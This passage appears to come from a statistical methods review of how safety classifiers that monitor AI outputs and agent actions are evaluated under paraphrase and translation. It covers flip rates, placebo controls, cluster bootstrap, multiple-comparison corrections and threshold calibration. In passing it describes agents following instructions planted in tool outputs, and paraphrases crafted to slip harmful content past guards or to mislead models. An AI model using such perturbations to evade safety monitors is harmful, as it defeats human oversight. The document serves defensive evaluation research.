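In practice some outputs are much easier to miss than others, so a miss on one paraphrase makes a miss on the next more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the independence formula is then an upper bound. They study repeated attempts at one question, but the same mathematics applies with misses in place of correct answers. Because (1 − θ)^*m* is a convex function of θ, its average over unequal values of θ is larger than its value at the average θ, so more outputs have no misses than the formula predicts.

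How much more slowly the rate grows depends on the correlation ρ between verdicts on two paraphrases of the same output. If θ follows a beta distribution, the share of outputs never missed is the product of

1 − *qM*/(*M* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *m* − 1, where *M* = 1/ρ − 1

For an average miss rate of 10%, this gives:

| Outputs missed at least once | *m* = 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
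| Independent misses | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 10% | 25% | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| ρ = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The same classifier can therefore have a worst-of-several rate of 21% or 45%, depending only on whether the researcher wrote 3 paraphrases or 20, so the rate means little without *m*, the number of paraphrases per output.

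Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, paraphrased questions about chest X-rays. One model, MedGemma-4B, changed its answer on 4.8% of individual paraphrases. It changed its answer at least once on 12.4% of the questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. These rates grow more slowly than independent flips would predict (13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%) and are close to what the beta formula gives with ρ = 0.1 (12.5%, 15.6% and 18.4%). The three groups contain different questions, so the number of paraphrases may not explain all of the rise.

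The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions wrongly. They counted errors only on questions that each model had first answered correctly:

| | Wrong on a single paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
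| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 25.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 56.9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9% | 46.4% | 86% |

DeepSeek-V3 does worse than Qwen2.5-32B on a single paraphrase but better on the worst of five, because its errors are concentrated on fewer questions. Both results are worth reporting, since either one alone would hide this difference. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports both for models that score progress towards a goal.

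Studies that use different numbers of paraphrases can be compared if they publish the number of misses for each output. If a classifier missed *c* of an output's *N* paraphrases, the chance that a random *m* of them include at least one miss is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *m*)/C(*N*, *m*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging this over outputs gives the worst-of-*m* rate for any *m* up to *N*. For example, an output with 2 misses in 10 paraphrases contributes 0.53 to a worst-of-three rate and 0.78 to a worst-of-five rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same calculation for repeated runs of AI agents.

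Paraphrases that change the meaning distort a worst-of-several rate more than an average, because a single one can change the result for an original. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the correct label, about 40% of originals with ten paraphrases would have at least one that did. Pinneri and Louizos tested their meaning filter on sentence pairs with human similarity scores. At its basic setting, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. This precision passed 90% only at settings that accepted less than 7% of the equivalent pairs. Precision is probably higher on real paraphrases, most of which do keep the meaning, but the filter still accepted some doubtful ones. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people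 in, so the classifier may have been right to score it differently.

Extra paraphrases also add less precision than their number suggests. When estimating the average miss rate, Bay and Yearick's formula treats *m* verdicts with correlation ρ as equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten paraphrases of each of 50 outputs yield 500 verdicts but only as much information as 135 independent ones, and adding more paraphrases could never raise that figure above 167. If the budget allows more labeling, adding new outputs is better than adding paraphrases. The confidence interval must also account for the correlation, which can be done with a bootstrap that resamples whole outputs.

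### The counts behind the percentages

As with Gao's rates, the printed decimals limit the possible group sizes. The smallest counts that fit are 3 of 5 for 60.00%, 5 of 14 for 35.71%, and 17 of 32 for 53.12%. Multiples such as 10 of 28 also fit, so these counts only illustrate how uncertain the rates could be. The 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for 3 of 5 and 16% to 61% for 5 of 14.

For the two Llama Guard models, the appendix to Pinneri and Louizos's paper contains enough rates to infer the actual counts. It divides the same answers by confidence, then at the 0.5 threshold, and then by confidence again after temperature scaling. This is a standard correction for overconfident scores that divides each score's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a constant. The log-odds are zero at *p* = 0.5, so the correction can move scores closer to the threshold but never across it. No verdict changes,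 and all three divisions must contain the same number of flipped answers:

| Flipped answers (inferred from published rates) | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Total flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, by confidence | 9 of 18 | 10 of 12 | 5 of about 2,020 | 24 |
| Split at 0.5 | 13 of 22 | | 11 of about 2,030 | 24 |
| By confidence, after scaling | 2 of 7 | 21 of 65 | 1 of about 1,980 | 24 |
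| Llama Guard 3 1B, by confidence | 21 of 28 | 20 of 26 | 16 of about 2,000 | 57 |
| Split at 0.5 | 31 of 39 | | 26 of about 2,010 | 57 |
| By confidence, after scaling | 9 of 16 | 43 of 91 | 5 of about 1,940 | 57 |

These counts reproduce every published rate for the two untrained models and imply about 2,050 answers for each. Doubling all the counts would also fit, but so many counts are unlikely to share a common factor. The counts for the other four classifiers are harder to determine from their rates.

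Llama Guard 3 8B's 50% is therefore probably 9 of 18, with an interval of 29% to 71%. The 1B model's 75% is 21 of 28, with an interval of 57% to 87%. The "unsafe" column can show that flips are common in this group, but it does not reliably show which classifier flips most.

The counts give little sign, for either model, that paraphrasing pushes verdicts mainly towards "safe". For the 8B model, 13 originals flipped from unsafe to safe and 11 flipped the other way. The rates are 59% and 0.5% because only 22 originals were judged unsafe, while about 2,030 were judged safe. For the 1B model, 31 flipped from unsafe to safe and 26 from safe to unsafe.

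The flip rate over all answers is 1.2% for the 8B model and 2.8% for the 1B model. The paper's summary figure, the "average" label flip rate, is 44.5% for the 8B model and 50.9% for the 1B model. It is the unweighted mean of the rates in the three confidence groups, so the 8B model's 12 ambiguous answers count as much as its 2,020 confidently safe ones. This average can fall without any change in verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos explain that temperature scaling lowered ShieldGemma 9B's rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3% only because it moved many stable answers into that group.

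### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

All these rates compare a classifier's verdict with its own earlier verdict. The answers have no human labels, so a flip from unsafe to safe may be a new miss or a corrected false alarm. A harmful answer that the classifier misses in every wording counts as stable. For example, a classifier that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%.

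Pinneri and Louizos trained safety classifiers to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, without using human labels. Training towards the mean of the paraphrases' scores often reduced label flips between paraphrases the most, but it also pushed scores towards "safe". Some models no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe, which Pinneri and Louizos describe as being robust "in a trivial sense". Accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of human-labelled responses, fell by about 0.7% of its starting value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

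Even without such training, flip rates are a poor guide to accuracy. ShieldGemma 9B and Granite Guardian 8B had similar average flip rates, 30% and 28%, but their accuracy on BeaverTails was 48% and 81%. In medical imaging, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a model that flipped on 74% of its predictions but was 78.7% accurate. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate of three models in one comparison, but 85% of its answers stayed the same when a blank image replaced the X-ray. Part of its consistency may therefore come from ignoring the image.

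*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, counts answers that stay correct separately from those that repeat the same error. For a safety classifier, this means sorting harmful outputs into those it catches in every wording, those it misses in every wording, and those it catches in only some wordings. Only the last group contributes to a flip rate.

Pinneri and Louizos prefer a training target that depends on how the paraphrases' scores are skewed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores, so the outliers cannot pull it towards "safe". If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the spread is symmetric, it is the 40th. Training with this target reduced the average flip rate across the six classifiers by about 58%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points,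 with changes ranging from −0.1 to +3.3. (The paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative gain.) The higher accuracy is good evidence that the method does more than push scores towards "safe", but it does not show whether misses or false alarms fell.

The fall in flips is less certain, because the trained classifier's scores determine which answers belong to each confidence group. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the average flip rate dropped from 50.9% to 18.2% after training. But by the same reconstruction, the number of flipped originals rose from 57 to 89, or from 2.8% to 4.3% of all answers. The trained model judged 87 originals unsafe, up from 39, and its "confidently unsafe" group grew from 28 answers to 41. Only 3 of those 41 flipped.

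The rise holds even without the reconstructed post-training counts. The trained 1B model flipped on 2.90% of the originals it judged safe and 36.78% of those it judged unsafe, so its overall rate is at least 2.90%. For the 8B model, the overall rate rose from 1.2% to at least 1.6%. Flips from "safe" became more common in five of the six classifiers. This could be an improvement if the paraphrases that the trained classifiers now flag are harmful, but only human labels can show whether they are. To compare flips before and after training, researchers should group the originals the same way both times, using the untrained classifier's scores or, better, human labels.

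## Translated requests, with a placebo and repeated runs

Unlike Pinneri and Louizos, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had human labels to show which changed verdicts were errors, and a control to show how many would have changed anyway. They tested 19 safety classifiers, which they call guards, on 1,220 labelled steps by AI agents, 352 unsafe and 868 safe. The classifiers judged each step in its original form and again with the user's request translated into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic.

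These classifiers judge an agent's actions rather than text. An agent asked to find a hotel, for example, calls one tool after another. Before each call, the classifier reads the user's request, the record of the agent's work so far and the planned call, then allows or blocks the call. A miss is an unsafe call it allows, and a false alarm is a safe call it blocks. The measurement problem is the same as with text, because the correct label stays fixed while part of the input changes.

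The steps come from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which ran chat models as agents in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. In the unsafe steps, the agent follows an instruction that a third party planted in a tool's output. The user's own request is harmless, so translating it doesn't change the harmful action or its label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also kept every tool call and result identical to the byte. A bad translation could still change what the user had authorised. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for these languages they relied on back-translation and two judge models. One judge accepted 51 of the 58 Amharic translations and the other 55, and the team repaired four.

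### What the placebo and the repeats measure

A placebo perturbation is a change that should have no effect, in this case a change of whitespace. Verdicts that flip after it show how unstable a classifier is without translation. A classifier may give different verdicts on identical input, and it may also react to trivial differences in the input. Repeated runs measure the first kind of instability, while a placebo measures both together.

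Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove run-to-run noise when a company hosts the model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four hosted judge models ten times at temperature 0 on identical pairs of answers. The share of verdicts that differed between two runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These judges compared the quality of answers, not their safety, but the noise probably comes from how servers batch and route requests, which would affect safety classifiers too.

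Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the hosted classifiers three times and the classifiers they deployed themselves once. Placebo flip rates ranged from 0.0% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 12.7% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for this task, flipped on 4.5% of steps. It ran on one machine without random sampling, so most of its flips probably reflect a real sensitivity to spacing.

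The placebo-adjusted flip rate is

**flip rate after translation − flip rate after the placebo**

With requests translated into Turkish, the hosted model GLM 5.2 flipped on 6.5% of steps, and Nemotron Nano 9B, a small open model, flipped on 2.8%. Their placebo rates were 6.1% and 1.2%. Subtracting these leaves 0.4 percentage points for GLM and 1.6 for Nemotron, so Nemotron has the higher adjusted rate.

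Subtraction makes sense because noise can only push a flip rate up from zero, but it underestimates the effect of translation. Suppose translation alone would flip a share *f* of verdicts and noise independently flips a share *e*. A verdict flipped twice ends up unchanged, so the observed rate is *f* + *e* − 2*fe*, and subtracting *e* leaves *f*(1 − 2*e*). This is 91% of the true effect for TS-Guard and only 75% for a classifier as noisy as gpt-oss-120b.

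Noise may also depend on the language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful prompt to chat models ten times in each of ten languages. The models refused less consistently in languages with little training data. If classifiers behave the same way, an English placebo understates the noise in Swahili, so the adjusted rate for Swahili is too high. Repeating the placebo on the translated request would show whether this happens.

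Comparing a classifier's verdict with its own earlier verdict does not replace a placebo. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how judge models handle garbled text, uses such a baseline and argues that it factors out the judges' inconsistency on clean input. The baseline does remove stable differences between judges, but a judge that varies from run to run will still give verdicts that differ from its own baseline.

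### Why recall needs a different correction

The change in recall has a sign, and flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the placebo turns 8 of 352 unsafe steps from detected to missed and another 8 from missed to detected. The flip rate on unsafe steps is 4.5%, but recall has not moved. If translation then lowers recall by 3 points, subtracting 4.5 would turn a loss into a gain. The proper correction uses the placebo as the baseline:

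**recall after translation − recall after the placebo**

Run-to-run noise on its own adds nothing to this difference on average, although it does make the estimate less precise.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded each request in English in six ways, from inserted typos to a human paraphrase. Under these rewordings gpt-oss-120b flipped on 12.4% to 14.9% of steps, close to its placebo rate of 12.7%. Yet its FPR fell under all six, by 3.2 to 5.6 points. Typos and polite padding are unlikely to have the same effect, so the original runs may have produced an unusually high FPR. A similar drop of about 4 points under the placebo would explain the result, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not report recall or FPR for the placebo.

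Repeated runs reduce this kind of error but not the error from sampling steps, because a hosted classifier's 3,660 verdicts still cover only 1,220 steps. GLM 5.2's placebo rate corresponds to about 74 flips. If all were on safe steps, run-to-run noise would give the FPR from a single run a standard error of about 0.7 points, and averaging three runs would lower that to 0.4. The standard error from sampling 868 safe steps is 1.6 points, even if the steps are independent. Ayyagari likewise found that the choice of prompts limited precision more than noise in the judge did.

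### How far recall and false alarms moved

| | Placebo flips | Original recall | Change in recall, points | Original FPR | Change in FPR, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 97.7% | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 98.8% | −0.4 to 0.0 | 7.2% | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | 99.7% | −0.1 to 0.0 | 31.3% | −1.1 to −1.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | 97.7% | −0.6 to +1.7 | 33.8% | −0.8 to +5.0 |
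| Gemma 4 12B | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0 | 30.3% | +0.2 to +2.8 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5% | 89.2% | −3.1 to +0.3 | 7.1% | −2.2 to +3.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2% | 54.0% | −7.4 to −3.1 | 17.2% | −1.4 to −0.6 |

The ranges show the lowest and highest change across languages (three languages for Claude and GLM, five for the others). The frontier models' results barely changed. Mid-sized open models tended to block more safe steps, and all the significant losses of recall were in classifiers with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

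Gemini's verdicts were stable under translation because they did not depend on the user's request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request from its input, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so the rest of the record was enough to determine its verdicts. The zeros for translated requests are therefore no evidence that Gemini would be equally stable if it relied on the translated text.

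The paper marks which changes have a 95% interval that excludes zero, but prints few of the limits. For classifiers that ran once, the rounded rates are enough to calculate approximate limits. Nemotron Nano 9B detected 190 of the 352 unsafe steps with the original requests and 164 with Amharic requests, a net loss of 26. It also blocked 12 fewer safe steps. These net changes account for 38 flips, but the published flip rate of 3.9% means there were 47 or 48. The other flips must cancel in pairs, either among the unsafe steps or among the safe ones, so the total is even and must be 48. The classifier therefore had 26 to 31 new misses and 0 to 5 recoveries, an induced miss rate of 14% to 16%.

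If steps are treated as independent, the Bonett-Price formula for paired verdicts gives the 7.4-point loss a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.2 points with no recoveries, or 4.0 to 10.7 with five. Nemotron 3.5's FPR on Amharic rose by 5.0 points. By the same reconstruction, that rise could reflect anything from 43 new false alarms with none removed (an interval of 3.5 to 6.4 points) to 69 new false alarms with 26 removed (2.7 to 7.1 points).

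Noise of the kind the placebo measures can explain at most 4.3 points of Nemotron Nano 9B's 7.4-point loss of recall. The model flipped on only 15 steps under the placebo, and recall would have fallen by 4.3 points if all 15 were unsafe steps that it newly missed. At least 3.1 points of the loss therefore remain unexplained. TS-Guard's 55 placebo flips could change recall by as much as 15.6 points, so the same argument can't rule out noise as the cause of its 3.1-point loss on Turkish.

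The English rewordings give a better check. All the changes for one classifier are measured against the same original run, so if recall in that run was unusually high by chance, every other condition would look like a loss. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall rose under some rewordings and fell under others, by at most 1.7 points, but it fell in all five languages. Its original recall was therefore probably not unusually high by chance.

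### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The intervals above assume that the steps are independent, but they aren't. The 1,220 steps come from 589 trajectories (complete records of an agent working on one task), which come from 58 user instructions. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test both eyes of a patient. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns that treating the two eyes as separate patients makes confidence intervals too narrow.

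A cluster bootstrap keeps related items together:

1. Sort the steps into clusters, such as all steps from one trajectory.
2. Draw clusters at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Include every step of each drawn cluster, with its verdicts both before and after translation, so that the pairing survives.
4. Compute the change in recall or FPR in this resample.
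5. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In an invented example, a classifier detects all 100 unsafe steps in English, ten from each of ten instructions. After translation, it misses every step from two of the instructions and detects the rest, so recall falls by 20 percentage points.

| Resampled unit | Standard error | 95% interval for the loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
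| 100 steps | 4.0 points | 12 to 28 points |
| 10 instructions | 12.6 points | 0 to 50 points |

Only two instructions produced the loss, so resampling steps makes it look better established than it is. Resampling instructions instead gives no loss in 11% of resamples, because those include neither of the two. The data are compatible with a translation problem that is rare among instructions in general.

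There is also a formula. Bowyer and colleagues give the clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of items in the same cluster:

**SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)**

Here *N* is the number of items, *y* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, *ȳ* is the average of *y*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. In the example, SE² is 0.2 × 0.8/100, or 0.0016. The pairs add 0.0144, for a total of 0.016. The square root is 0.126, or 12.6 points, the same as the bootstrap result.

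The example is extreme because steps from the same instruction always agree. With *m* items per cluster and a correlation ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). This factor is 3.2 in the example but would be 1.7 if ρ were 0.2. With real data, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*) found that the median interval became roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide when they resampled whole patients instead of sequences of blood tests.

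Resampling clusters does not fix the bootstrap's poor coverage in small samples, and the number of clusters now has to be large. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from the clustered standard error also contained the true rate too rarely when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The cluster bootstrap itself did better in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of repeated diagnostic tests on the same animals. Its coverage was close to 95% or higher, while the ordinary bootstrap worked only when differences between animals were negligible.

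### Trajectories or instructions?

Demirkiran and Ernstberger resampled the 589 trajectories, but each instruction has only one translation per language, which all its trajectories share. If the Turkish version of one request causes a classifier to make an error, the same error can appear in ten or thirty trajectories, and the bootstrap counts each as separate evidence.

The study's own examples show how much this matters. On Turkish, Gemma 4 26B went from blocking 62% to blocking 97% of the 69 steps that belong to one long request with several numbered tasks. That is about 24 more blocked steps. Gemma's recall was 100% both before and after, so all of them were safe steps. Its FPR on Turkish rose by 2.9 points in total, or about 25 of the 868 safe steps. One instruction therefore accounts for almost the entire rise, and the other 57 together for about one step. (For a second copy of the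 model, which the researchers deployed themselves, the rise was only 21 steps.)

Those 69 steps come from about 33 trajectories, at roughly two steps each, so nearly every resample of trajectories will include many of them. A resample of the 58 instructions leaves this instruction out 36% of the time, and without it the rise almost disappears, so an interval from resampling instructions would reach down to about zero.

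Single requests also had a large effect on the results of two other models. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B blocked about 19 more steps of one travel request after translation into Amharic, while its total number of blocked steps across all instructions rose by only 17. In Turkish, TS-Guard's verdicts flipped on 21 of the 26 steps of a request for a Paris hotel, nearly a fifth of all its Turkish flips.

The right unit to resample depends on the population a researcher wants to describe. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that clustering follows from the design of a study, either because researchers sampled whole clusters or because they assigned the treatment by cluster. Both apply here, because the benchmark's developers chose a set of instructions and generated several trajectories from each, and the translators worked instruction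 by instruction. Resampling trajectories only estimates how the classifier would do on new trajectories for the same 58 requests in the same translations. Anyone who deploys a classifier needs to know how it would do on other requests, so the instruction is the better unit.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge in their limitations that their intervals are "likely too narrow" for this reason. They don't give intervals clustered by instruction in any of the paper's five appendices, but they have released all 489,000 verdicts, so clustered intervals can be computed without new runs.

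It would also have problems. Rules of thumb in *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) for the number of clusters needed range from 20, if all are the same size, to about 42. The 58 instructions exceed that range, but they differ in size, which lowers the effective number of clusters. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) shows that the usual methods fail when single clusters hold a substantial share of the data. Here one instruction has 69 of 1,220 steps, nearly 6%. A simple safeguard is to recompute each change with one instruction left out at a time, which would have exposed the problem for Gemma on Turkish.

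For recall, even clustering by instruction may be too fine. According to Mou and colleagues, the source environment has only 27 planted goals, so unsafe steps from different instructions can involve the same harmful action. A researcher can account for both groupings by adding the variance clustered by instruction to the variance clustered by goal, then subtracting the variance clustered by instruction-goal pair.

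### Thirty-nine significant shifts in 77 pairs

Each of the 77 classifier-language pairs has two comparisons, one for recall and one for FPR, for a total of 154. In 39 pairs, the 95% interval for at least one comparison excludes zero.

If translation had no average effect and the intervals were accurate, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false positive. A pair with two independent comparisons would have a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of at least one, which gives an expected 7.5 such pairs among 77. The expected number is lower in practice because recall did not change at all in more than twenty of the recall comparisons, usually because the classifier blocks every unsafe step in every language. Without those comparisons and the zeros in Gemini's FPR, chance would produce about six pairs. The pairs share steps and translations, so their errors are correlated, which does not change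 the expected number but makes unusually high counts more likely.

Thirty-nine is far more than six. But this calculation relies on the intervals, and intervals that are too narrow produce more false positives. With about ten trajectories per instruction, a modest correlation between trajectories of the same instruction is enough to change the picture:

| Correlation between trajectories | True standard error relative to the calculated one | False positives per comparison | Pairs expected by chance |
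|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 6 |
| 0.14 | 1.5 | 19% | about 21 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 33% | about 35 |

"Chance" in the lower rows includes which requests happened to be in the benchmark. Translation may change the verdicts on some of them in opposite directions, with no overall effect on requests in general. Nobody has published the correlation, so the count of 39 is weak evidence about how many classifiers translation affects. The steady loss of recall in a single classifier across five languages is more convincing.

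A researcher making many comparisons can use the Holm correction to keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. The researcher sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*k*, the second with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point are significant.

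For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, the Holm thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass and the third fails, so the fourth is not significant either, although it is below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.0125 for all four, would find only the first significant. Holm gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer significant results, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values.

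With 154 comparisons, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/154, or 0.0003, which requires a change of about 3.6 standard errors. If steps were independent, Nemotron Nano 9B's loss of recall on Amharic would be 4.3 to 5.1 standard errors, depending on the number of recoveries. It would pass the threshold only if clustering raised the standard error by no more than 20% to 40%. For Nemotron 3.5's rise in FPR, the limit is between 20% and 80%. If clustering raised the standard error as much as Lübberstedt and colleagues found, the first result would fail the threshold, and the second might too.

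The study's bootstrap used 1,000 resamples, which is too few to support a Holm correction anyway. The smallest nonzero two-sided p-value it can produce is 2/1,000, six times the first Holm threshold. Reaching that threshold takes more than 6,000 resamples, and estimating such a small p-value reliably takes tens of thousands.

Making fewer comparisons helps more than adding resamples. Demirkiran and Ernstberger registered a single primary outcome in advance, the adjusted flip rate over all English rewordings, which stayed at or below 1.4 points for the classifiers in the original plan. They later added Swahili, Amharic and the small classifiers, fixing the plan for each addition before running it. For translation, they could have specified one test per classifier, on recall averaged over languages. With 17 classifiers, Holm's first threshold would then be p = 0.003, which requires a loss of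 about 3 standard errors. Nemotron Nano 9B loses an average of 4.6 points over the five languages, so it would pass if the standard error, clustered by instruction, is about 1.5 points or less.

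## False alarms on rephrased harmless prompts, and the choice of threshold

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that several classifiers blocked more safe steps after translation, although their recall hardly changed. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five safety classifiers on 150 harmless prompts and their paraphrases. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. After Punjabi recalibrated the thresholds, the range of false alarm rates narrowed to between 11% and 23%, but detection of harmful prompts from JailbreakBench fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%.

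The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, so the false-alarm rates are probably much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

Recalibration reduced false alarms on harmless prompts, but it also reduced detection of harmful ones, so the two rates need to be considered together. After recalibration, four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of harmful prompts, with an FPR of at least 11%. Their FNR and FPR add up to between 97% and 113%, compared with 100% for flagging at random. These four were therefore hardly better than chance at the new thresholds, at least when the safe prompts are this difficult. Llama Guard 4 did better, still detecting 42% of harmful prompts.

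### How the recalibration works

Punjabi's method is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by ranking. The classifier scores a new item and *n* items known to be safe, with higher scores meaning more harmful. The new item's p-value is

**p = (1 + number of safe items scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)**

and the classifier flags the item if *p* is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate α. *GridAnchor* (2026), which uses the same formula to check AI messages in power systems, states the guarantee: a safe item has a chance of at most α of being flagged. If no scores are tied, the chance is also at least α − 1/(*n* + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% rate needs at least 19 safe items and a 1% rate at least 99.

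In Punjabi's main version, each prompt has its own threshold, based on paraphrases. A simpler version, split-conformal calibration, uses one stored set of safe items for all prompts.

Setting a separate threshold for each prompt may explain part of the lost detection. Suppose the method compares a harmful prompt with nine equally harmful paraphrases. A classifier that scores all ten about equally will rank the original first only one time in ten, even if it detects the harm in every version. Punjabi describes the four weakest results as close to a "structural floor", which is what such a ranking would produce. The fall in detection is therefore weaker evidence of how much detection would be lost under a single, stricter threshold.

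The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new score and the safe scores is equally likely. This condition holds if the items are independent draws from one population. It fails if, for example, the paraphrasing model makes text more formal and the classifier gives formal text lower scores. The originals would then rank too high, and the method would flag too many of them.

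A threshold set on one population of safe prompts can produce more false alarms on another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal states, the FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since by the paper's calculation it would raise the measured rate to at most about 9% with 200 safe prompts. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 it also lowered average detection across twelve families of harmful prompts from 96.5% to 57.0%.

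One possible repair is to give more weight to the safe items that most resemble the new inputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed for three of four safety classifiers. The weight-estimation step separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old item the same minimum weight. Compressing the data first helped in the one kind of shift where Leong retested the method. Collecting new safe items from the population of interest is more reliable.

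### Shifted scores and weaker separation

A perturbation can raise the FNR by lowering the scores of harmful and safe items alike, so that fewer of either reach the old threshold. Lowering the threshold then recovers the lost harmful items without flagging more safe ones than before. A perturbation can also raise the FNR by making the two groups' scores overlap more. In that case, lowering the threshold enough to catch the lost harmful items also flags more safe ones than before.

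The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) helps tell these apart when scores are available. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold, and the AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one. Shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives two clear cases of the first kind. Shire and Kim trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal states, set each threshold for a 1% FPR, and then replaced the language model with a newer version. The prompts stayed the same, so this is not a perturbation in the usual sense, but the arithmetic is identical. In one update, detection fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. In another, detection rose from 40% to 79%, but the FPR also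 rose from 1% to 15%. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold on stored safe prompts, detection was 35%, slightly lower than before the update.

However, the safe scores shifted by different amounts. Among 120 cases where the FPR had changed substantially, a model that shifted all safe scores equally predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32. A model that also allowed the spread of the scores to change did so in 103.

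Detectors can also become worse at separating attacks from harmless inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that a measure of this separation fell by 34% to 52% for the two larger detectors of planted instructions it tested when the type of attack changed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Most perturbation studies publish verdicts without scores. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, can still separate the two kinds of damage if one accepts its assumptions. In the usual version, the scores of safe items and of harmful items follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the two quantities that follow. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With *H* for the detection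 rate, *F* for the FPR and *z* for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

A classifier that flags at random has a *d′* of zero. A positive *c* means that the classifier leans towards "safe". Lowering the scores has the same effect on *c* as raising the threshold, so we cannot tell from verdicts alone which one changed.

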